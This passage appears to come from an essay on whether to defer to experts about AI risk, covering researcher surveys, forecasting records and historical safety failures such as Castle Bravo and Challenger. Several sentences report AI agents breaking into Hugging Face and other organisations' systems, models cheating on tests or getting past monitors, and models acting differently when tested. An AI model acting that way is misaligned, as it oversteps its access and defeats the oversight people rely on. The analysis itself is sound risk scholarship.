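Levy wants to change novices' surroundings so that people who look trustworthy are more often trustworthy, instead of asking novices to solve this problem themselves. When trade between strangers grew, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, so institutions such as trade associations and stock exchanges developed. For AI, the equivalent might include evaluators who are free to publish what they find and common rules for reporting incidents. But a student choosing a career or a minister considering a law has to trust somebody before those institutions exist. Levy advises them to "trust well", and admits that this may not be very useful advice.

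Communities may be able to learn whom to trust. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2025) used a large set of real people's probability judgements to simulate groups whose members gave more weight to peers who had outperformed them. The groups learned to defer to the better performers without anyone labelling them as experts, and they learned faster when members shared information about reputations. This method needs questions with known answers, so it could help us find out who predicts the next model's behaviour well, but not directly who is right about superintelligence.

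### How modest to be

Gregory Lewis thinks most people defer far too little. He argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that we should give hardly any weight to the view we find most persuasive, and should instead follow an idealised consensus of experts. Part of his case is that when two people who are equally well informed and reason equally well disagree, neither has a reason to prefer a conclusion just because it is their own. The case for favouring one's own view is weaker still for an outsider who disagrees with better-informed people.

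Lewis also argues that people who dismiss experts as biased need a criticism that applies to the experts but not equally to themselves. An outsider who says that money distorts the laboratories' judgement still has to explain why their own judgement is any better.

Yudkowsky defended nearly the opposite view at about the same time, in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He agreed that an outsider should not expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading on it, and the trade corrects the price. But many institutions lack this kind of correction. Decision-makers may gain nothing by being right, and people who know better may be unable to intervene, so a known mistake can survive for years.

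Yudkowsky's best-known example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. The bank changed course in 2013, and he took the economic growth that followed as confirmation. One case is weak evidence, since economies grow for many reasons and people remember their successes. He had also sided with economists who already criticised the bank, which takes less knowledge than working out a monetary policy alone.

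By Yudkowsky's test, an outsider has little hope of beating the laboratories at predicting a model's loss, because bad predictions waste a great deal of the laboratories' money. The laboratories have weaker incentives to discover that their whole approach will fail on some future system. A researcher who showed this might become famous, but would also be telling the company to abandon its business. The critics' incentives are not much better, because nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a serious error could survive in AI research, but not that one has.

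Modesty does not settle the question either, because someone has to decide whose consensus to follow. Machine-learning researchers, safety researchers, professional forecasters and security engineers all know something relevant, and none of them is obviously the expert on superintelligence. People choose among them using their own view of the problem, which Lewis wanted them to set aside. Another objection is that a modest person would have to give up strong modesty if experts on knowledge rejected it, a point raised in a discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary of his essay.

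Deference can also make a group learn more slowly. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* described simulations, not yet published, in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each guess is

D × (crowd's average so far) + (1 − D) × (own observation),

where D is the degree of deference. If D is 0.8, each new person moves the average only a fifth as far as someone who reported their own observation. Early mistakes therefore last longer, even though each person may make a better guess by deferring.

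People can avoid much of this by reporting their own impression separately from what they believe after taking everyone else's views into account, as other commenters on *In defence of epistemic modesty* suggested. Shah did this in 2019, when he said that his 90% was an impression formed before he considered other researchers' opinions. Others can then combine his impression with theirs without counting the same opinion twice.

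### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Even someone who fully trusts an expert should not always adopt the expert's number. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using physicists' arguments that the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. An argument for a very low risk may contain a mistake in its theory, its model or its calculations. The total risk is therefore

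P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument).

Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of disaster if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000, which is 100 times the risk they claimed. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the engineers revised their figure to one in a billion without making the argument any more reliable, the total would hardly change.

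For AI, both 1% figures are probably too low. Safety cases for frontier models are new, so it would be surprising if only one in 100 were flawed. People also disagree most about the risk if the argument fails. If both figures are 10%, the total risk is about one in 100, however small a risk the developer claims.

The same reasoning applies to arguments for disaster, though it changes high estimates less dramatically. Suppose a critic's argument implies a 95% chance of catastrophe, but the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be only 5%. The overall risk is then 68%, much lower than the critic claims but still very high.

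A developer can reduce the risk from a flawed safety argument by adding an independent safeguard. Suppose a company argues that its model is aligned and also that the model cannot escape its sandbox. If each argument has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But if both depend on the same mistaken assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way when it knows it is being tested, they can fail together. Outside reviewers who use the company's own tests could easily miss that mistake.

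## What AI researchers believe about risk, and how their forecasts have fared

In one large survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In another, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest concern. Anyone deferring to the field has to account for both results.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. A team at University College London thought it was a mistake to ask for probabilities, so in mid-2024 it asked researchers an open question instead and published the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how well researchers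 knew the main ideas of AI safety. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave their own estimates.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | Chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, in four wordings | 38% to 51% gave at least 10% |
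| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Field | 111 AI researchers and engineers | Are catastrophic risks from advanced AI generally overstated? | 43% agreed |
| Summit attendees | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

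### What the questions measured

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. But the answers to their open question varied so much that even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 11%. They also counted several related worries separately from existential risk: alignment and control (4% of answers), advanced AI (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%), and human disempowerment (1%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of answers, and probably less, because one answer could count under up to three headings.

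Few researchers, then, rank losing control of AI as their top concern. We can't infer from this how many would give it a 10% chance, since someone can take a remote disaster seriously and still worry more about fraud or unemployment, which are already happening.

AI Impacts had the opposite problem, because it asked everyone about extinction, including people who had hardly thought about it. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised how AI Impacts framed the question.

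AI Impacts tried to guard against this by varying the wording. All respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of very advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 38% put at least 10% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The share giving at least 10% was 47% for the general question, 41% for the one covering only the next hundred years, and 51% for the one specifying that people would be unable to control AI.

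These similar results suggest that no single phrase produced the finding. But all four questions mentioned extinction and asked for a number, so they can't show what researchers would have said without that prompt. The answers are also not quite coherent, because the median was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the one about extinction from AI in general. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

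Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when they were first shown the odds of other unlikely events. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who have more practice with numbers, but nobody has measured it among them.

Estimates also depend on whether the question includes disempowerment. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Someone who thinks humans might permanently lose power but survive would give a lower estimate in that tournament than to AI Impacts, whose question included disempowerment.

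AI Impacts' 2023 survey found both optimism and concern among AI researchers. 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. The survey also asked about Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced system will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. Someone who deferred to this group when choosing a career would take the problem seriously but find little encouragement to drop other research for it.

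### Who answers, and who chooses safety work

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the 2023 survey. The share of everyone contacted who would have given at least 10% on the general extinction question could in principle be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 85% would have, to 92%, if all of them would have.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* why she thinks the bias is small. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks, and AI Impacts paid participants. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit when extinction came up. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave at least 10% on the general question, 41% of the remaining respondents would still have done so.

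Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought about these social effects only a little or very little also gave a median of 5%, so committed worriers cannot have produced the headline figure. But many of the estimates behind that figure therefore came from people who had barely considered the question. The figure is good evidence that concern extends well beyond the safety community, but it is not a reliable estimate of the risk.

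The two teams also disagree about the London survey's response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, and AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Of the 99,516 people invited, O'Donovan and colleagues appear to count the 7,595 who started the survey, while AI Impacts appears to count only the 4,260 whose responses O'Donovan's team analysed.

Neither survey provides much evidence about the views of the people who build the most capable models. Universities and research organisations employed 77% of the London respondents. AI Impacts carried out another survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

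The 1,580 people in that later survey were more worried. The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, and across the three wordings 51% put the risk at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. About a third wanted slower progress, as in 2023, but the share who wanted it "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

All these answers from the wider field predate the 2026 incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a newer survey by the news site Cybernews, from early October 2026. Of the 103 researchers surveyed, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few respondents, these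 percentages could easily be off by nine points, even if the sample was random.

The summit attendees were much more worried than any of these groups. Half of them gave estimates between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Their question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not just AI, which raises the figures somewhat. But it matters more that most of them had chosen to spend their careers on such risks.

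Self-selection alone could explain the gap between safety specialists and other researchers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, apparently the one by AI Impacts, as 1%, 10% and 25%. Suppose only the most worried quarter of those researchers moved into safety work. All of them would put the risk at 25% or more, so their median would be at least as high as the summit's, even if none of them had learned anything new about the risk. Safety specialists may also have learned something that other researchers haven't, but we can't tell from the gap whether they have.

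Self-selection can work the other way at the laboratories. A researcher who thinks building AGI is very likely to kill everyone has a strong reason to turn down a job building it. Some worried people join anyway, hoping to make the work safer, so the effect on opinion inside the companies is hard to guess.

### Does knowledge cause worry?

Field's survey bears on whether the specialists have learned something others haven't. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, a more demanding definition than usual.

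Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. In Field's detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and the other 16% must have known a little about it. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, but these results show that at least 37% had.

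The least worried people were also the least familiar with such terms. Field asked about scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the idea at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

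The relationship is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which when squared means that differences in familiarity account for roughly 5% of the variation in that opinion. Some of even this may come from a few people. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a safety fellowship in Cambridge, and they would naturally be both knowledgeable and worried. If there were ten of them, all familiar with scalable oversight and none convinced by the off switch, excluding them would raise the 15% to about 25%.

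Worry about AI may also lead people to learn about alignment, rather than the other way around. Someone who becomes anxious about AI, perhaps after reading a novel or talking to a friend, may go on to read about alignment and pick up its vocabulary. Someone who thinks the subject is silly has little reason to. Similarly, people who know astrological terms are presumably more likely to believe in astrology, but this doesn't show that learning the terms would persuade sceptics.

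In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned each person one of four passages to read and compared their opinions before and after. Three passages were warnings about AI or other technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Worry increased slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes worry, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey and reading a short passage is very different from months of study.

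Respondents could accept an idea from AI safety without knowing the term for it. Most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term describes. Those who agreed may have worked this out for themselves or picked it up from films.

The AI Impacts survey found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, but again it is unclear whether the thinking or the concern came first. A better study would follow new machine-learning students for several years, or offer a course on alignment to a random half of those who applied. Ignorance of the arguments can't explain every disagreement, since Shah, Narayanan and Kapoor all know them well and none of them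 thinks catastrophe is the default outcome.

### How researchers' forecasts have fared

Some of researchers' many predictions about AI's capabilities can already be checked. AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than AGI as most people use the term. In 2022, the combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In the 2023 survey, about 14 months later, that date was 13 years earlier, at 2047. According to Portfolio, the December 2024 survey brought it forward again, to 2042.

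A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to tell which way their next revision will go. If they expected to give a higher probability next year, they should already have raised it. Writing *p*ₜ for the probability they give at time *t*, this means

*p*ₜ = E[*p*ₜ₊₁],

so the probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give next time. One large revision doesn't break this rule, because there may have been surprising news, and the release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys surprised many people. But AI Impacts' date has moved earlier in every survey since 2016, when it was 2061. A few more moves in the same direction would suggest that researchers are habitually slow to revise their forecasts.

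The date also depends heavily on how AI Impacts asks for it. In 2023, half the researchers named a year for each of several probabilities, and their combined forecast put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for set years, and their combined forecast put it 34 years away. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. The wording stayed almost the same from one survey to the next, so the 13-year shift between surveys was a real change in opinion, but it is smaller than the difference wording can make. Grace and colleagues take this sensitivity as a sign that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide.

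When AI Impacts asked about particular tasks, the forecasts moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of success came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. The researchers also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem in mathematics. That forecast looks badly wrong after the run of mathematical results in 2026.

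Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, provide a clearer test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached that standard. The experts were closer, but both groups would have been badly unprepared if they had relied on their own forecasts.

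More recent forecasts may have the same fault. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest task that models would complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Experts therefore seem to have expected progress to slow sharply almost at once. The institute judged in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

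Experts were still closer to the trend than the public, whose median date was 2037. So the record gives outsiders a reason to trust experts over the public, but also to expect capabilities to arrive sooner than the typical expert predicts.

Readers can also misunderstand a forecast because of how it is reported. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked the members of its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as if it were the chance of that scenario. The two numbers can be very different, because an expert who was certain that progress would be slow might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute changed the wording after a blogger called titotal objected, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

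### How the critics' forecasts have fared

The critics' forecasts deserve the same scrutiny. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed Yudkowsky's record because he thought people were deferring to Yudkowsky too much. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build a superhuman AI, probably by around 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he argued that a small AI project with a few key insights might race ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected gradual progress from many sources. Garfinkel thought later events fitted Hanson's view better.

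Garfinkel acknowledged that he had focused on the failures. The two earliest predictions are also weak evidence about Yudkowsky now, because he made them when he was very young and later abandoned them. The argument with Hanson is more relevant, because Yudkowsky expected disaster partly because he thought one project could suddenly leap ahead. So far, the leading models have come from companies that spend billions of dollars on data and computing power, and several rivals are usually close behind. This counts against his view of how AI would develop, though AI that improves itself could still produce a sudden lead.

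Yudkowsky made a better forecast than Christiano about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad. In late 2021 he put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at 16% or more, while Christiano put it at 8%, so neither thought it likely. When it happened, it was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by a factor of only about two.

Other critics have expected faster progress than has occurred. In April 2025, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. When they graded their own predictions for 2025, they found that progress on what they could measure had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a rate at which a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months. Most of their descriptive predictions were roughly on schedule.

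AI experts and superforecasters have tended to underestimate recent progress, while this group of critics overestimated it. Someone planning for the next few years might reasonably expect progress somewhere between the two groups' forecasts.

A near-term forecasting record may not show who is right about the long run, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those with longer timelines predicted 2025 slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median date for AGI was at one point around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has publicly argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about whether better test scores will soon lead to automated research and large changes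 in the economy, which one more year of test scores can't settle.

### From capability to safety

Judgements about safety depend on more than how quickly capability grows. A simple way to separate the questions is

P(catastrophe) = P(a dangerous system is built) × P(catastrophe | a dangerous system is built).

Most forecasting records test only the first factor, the chance that a dangerous system will be built. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of such a system within five years, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if developers build one. They then estimate the risk over those years at 2%. If faster progress persuades them that the system is 80% likely, their estimate rises to 8%. That is a good reason to worry more, but the progress has not shown whether the 10% was right.

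Researchers' estimates of risk evidently don't always rise when they expect powerful AI sooner. Earlier arrival would leave developers less time to solve safety problems, but new systems can also turn out to be easier or harder to control than people expected. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys moved 13 years earlier, yet the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. By December 2024 the date had moved earlier again, but this time worry on the general extinction question had risen.

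Underestimating capability still matters because laboratories decide which safeguards a model needs partly by predicting what it will be able to do. A developer who expects too little may install safeguards too late. Outsiders who have seen experts make this mistake repeatedly have a reason to ask for a wider margin of safety, but the mistake doesn't show that the critics are right about alignment.

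Predictions about how AI systems will behave are more direct evidence, and the surveys contain a few. In 2023, 61% of researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices. AI Impacts also asked about 11 traits that at least some leading systems might have by 2043, and the median researcher gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 might count as an early example of power-seeking, since they gained access that nobody had given them. But they did it during a test, and most people would mean much more by seeking power than breaking into one company's systems.

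Forecasters could test judgements about safety more often by making narrower predictions. Before a laboratory tests a new model, its researchers and outside critics could each write down how often they expect the model to cheat on a set of tasks or get past a monitor, then compare their answers with the result a few weeks later. This would show whose understanding of today's models is good enough to predict how the next one will misbehave, though it would not settle who is right about superintelligence.

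## How the builders of other dangerous technologies judged their own work

Engineers and scientists judged the safety of dangerous inventions long before language models existed, and we know the outcomes of many of those judgments. Some of the builders were right. Of those who were wrong, some lacked knowledge that nobody had at the time, while others had the knowledge but also had a reason not to use it.

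### Two calculations in the nuclear weapons programme

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The explosion would heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused, the fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea, but it alarmed Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton thought it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance.

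Teller then helped check his own suggestion. He, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, but the physicists had settled the question among themselves before the test.

They reasoned that the reaction could spread only if the heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they fly past nuclei, and air is so transparent that this radiation escapes. The reaction dies out if the following ratio is above 1:

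safety factor = energy lost / energy gained.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that fast-moving nuclei reacted whenever they collided, that every reaction released as much energy as an especially energetic one, and that all this energy stayed where it was produced. Even with these assumptions, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, its value at around 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material completely to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, while the Nagasaki bomb burned about one kilogram.

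They were right, but they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. At the first test, the flash lasted longer than James Conant, a senior science adviser, had expected, and he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Los Alamos did much worse at predicting the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

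The usual explanation, which Brookings' *Castle Bravo* repeats, is that the designers ignored a reaction in the bomb's lithium fuel. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. Fast neutrons can turn lithium-7 into tritium, which then adds to the explosion. The timing made this explanation plausible. In March 1954 a Los Alamos physicist published the first observation of lithium-7 producing tritium in this way, though he measured only part of the effect. By July the laboratory's estimate of the reaction's strength was more than six times higher.

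But Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, argue in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the explanation is wrong. Modern calculations at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield, and the rival laboratory at Livermore got similar results when asked to check. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but few records survive, and the real cause may never be known.

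For decades, even internal Los Alamos documents gave the wrong reason for one of the laboratory's most famous mistakes. This matters because iterative correction depends on finding the cause of a failure. Weapons designers could get better at predicting yields even with a wrong diagnosis, because they ran hundreds more tests and could compare each result with the prediction, but someone who can survive only one failure has to diagnose it correctly.

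Bravo's designers also had a harder question to answer than the physicists who ruled out ignition. The physicists only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so they could choose every uncertain number to make the danger look worse and check whether their conclusion still held. The designers had to predict a particular yield, and their estimate could be too high or too low. AI developers can use the physicists' method to some extent, for example by assuming that a model is hostile when they design its sandbox. But the physicists had a theory of what energy could do, and no comparable theory limits what a hostile and very capable model could do. A worst-case argument may also contain a mistake, a possibility that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg include in their calculation.

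### Error ranges that are too narrow

The hobbyist site Sonicbomb, a weak source, reports that Carson Mark, who led theoretical design at Los Alamos, thought Bravo might exceed its calculated yield by as much as 20%. If so, even he greatly underestimated the excess.

Physicists have made the same mistake when measuring quantities that pose no danger. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, looked at the history of measurements of quantities such as the speed of light. Physicists report each measurement with an estimate of its likely error, which later measurements can test. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, explain that if the stated errors were right and followed a normal distribution, about 2% of new results would fall more than 2.3 standard deviations from the previous result. The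 actual share was between 10% and 40%.

Sometimes one bad assumption caused the error. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil fall through air. He used a faulty value for the air's viscosity, and Henrion and Fischhoff note that his answer was wrong by three standard deviations. The error went undiscovered for 15 years. Measuring thousands more drops would not have revealed it, because he would have used the same viscosity value for each one.

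*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) repeated this kind of test on 41,000 measurements from physics, medicine and other fields. For physical constants, about 8% of the comparisons between two measurements showed a gap of more than five standard deviations. On a bell curve, fewer than one in a million would. Researchers at a particle accelerator near Geneva did not realise for several years that current leaking from nearby railway lines was affecting their measurements, so their error range did not allow for it.

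Wanting to agree with colleagues may explain some of this. Bailey found that physics measurements made close together in time agreed better than those made further apart. But he also found that when laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results, and so had little reason to shade their answers, their results still differed by more than five standard deviations in 12% of comparisons. People can therefore be badly overconfident about their own work even when they have little incentive to be.

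Experience helped with some tasks. Six leading national laboratories had far fewer extreme disagreements than usual when they measured quantities like length and mass, but not when they measured the mercury in salmon and similar quantities. This fits Kahneman and Klein's point that an expert can be good at one task and poor at a related one. Physicists also correct themselves fairly quickly, since the uncertainty in their measurements of constants has halved roughly every seven or eight years. AI researchers can do the same for anything they can measure repeatedly, such as how often a model cheats on a given test. But when they estimate something they have never measured, they should probably widen their error ranges well beyond what feels natural.

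Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on error ranges that were too narrow. They pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors slices of the payments. The safest slice lost money only if a large share of borrowers stopped paying. To work out how often that would happen, banks had to estimate how likely borrowers were to default together.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose an investment loses money only if at least five of ten loans default, and each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.16%, or one in 600. Now suppose that there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, in which each loan has a 55% chance of defaulting, and that otherwise the chance is 5%. Each loan still has an overall 10% chance of defaulting, since

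0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10.

But the chance that at least five default rises to about 7.4%. Someone who got the risk of every individual loan right could still underestimate the risk of the investment by a factor of 45.

The models drew heavily on data from years in which American house prices had not fallen nationwide. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. On a bell curve, even one such day should not have occurred in the history of the universe, so the model was wrong. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006.

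Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers in 2005 that pay in finance encouraged people to take hidden risks, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called his premise "slightly Luddite". Incentives played a part. Banks paid the agencies that rated their products and could take their business elsewhere, and traders collected bonuses before the losses appeared. The banks had made money by not asking whether the products were safe, but they also seem to have believed they were, since several large banks kept many of the supposedly safest slices and lost tens of billions of dollars on them.

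### Warnings before the Challenger accident

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from management. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

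NASA lost a shuttle on two of its 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers who said 1 in 100 were close. Feynman could have got near that figure without knowing any rocket engineering. A safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or 1 in 24. Feynman thought better parts and inspections might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not down to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the figures came from rockets without crews, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

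The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Those at Rocketdyne, which built the shuttle's main engines, put the risk of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300 and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. Since the engines' own builders rated the risk far lower than other engineers did, trusting technical staff over managers is too simple a rule for outsiders.

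Engineers had seen O-rings damaged on earlier flights. In one case, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one third of its radius. Experiments suggested that a seal would fail only if the damage were three times as deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a formula fitted to scattered data, and some of the measurements were twice what it predicted.

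The rules for the engines' turbine blades weakened in a similar way. At first, engineers could approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. When blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at roughly the time when the earliest known cracks had appeared, which left no margin. Finally, some argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had failed. The argument for each step seemed logical, and each step helped the shuttle stay on schedule.

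The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing, but their managers overruled them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* quotes Feynman describing the accident as the last in a sequence of "warning after warning after warning". People lower in the organisation knew of the danger, so the failure was mostly in not using what they knew. Feynman could not tell whether senior managers had exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding or had sincerely believed it was that safe because they hardly communicated with their engineers, but the difference mattered little to someone deciding whether to fly.

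NASA did much better with the shuttle's software. A separate group tested it as a suspicious customer would and treated every error as serious. The group found only about six errors during final checks in all the years of programming. Feynman saw no sign that people there were gradually lowering their standards, though managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because the software had such a good record.

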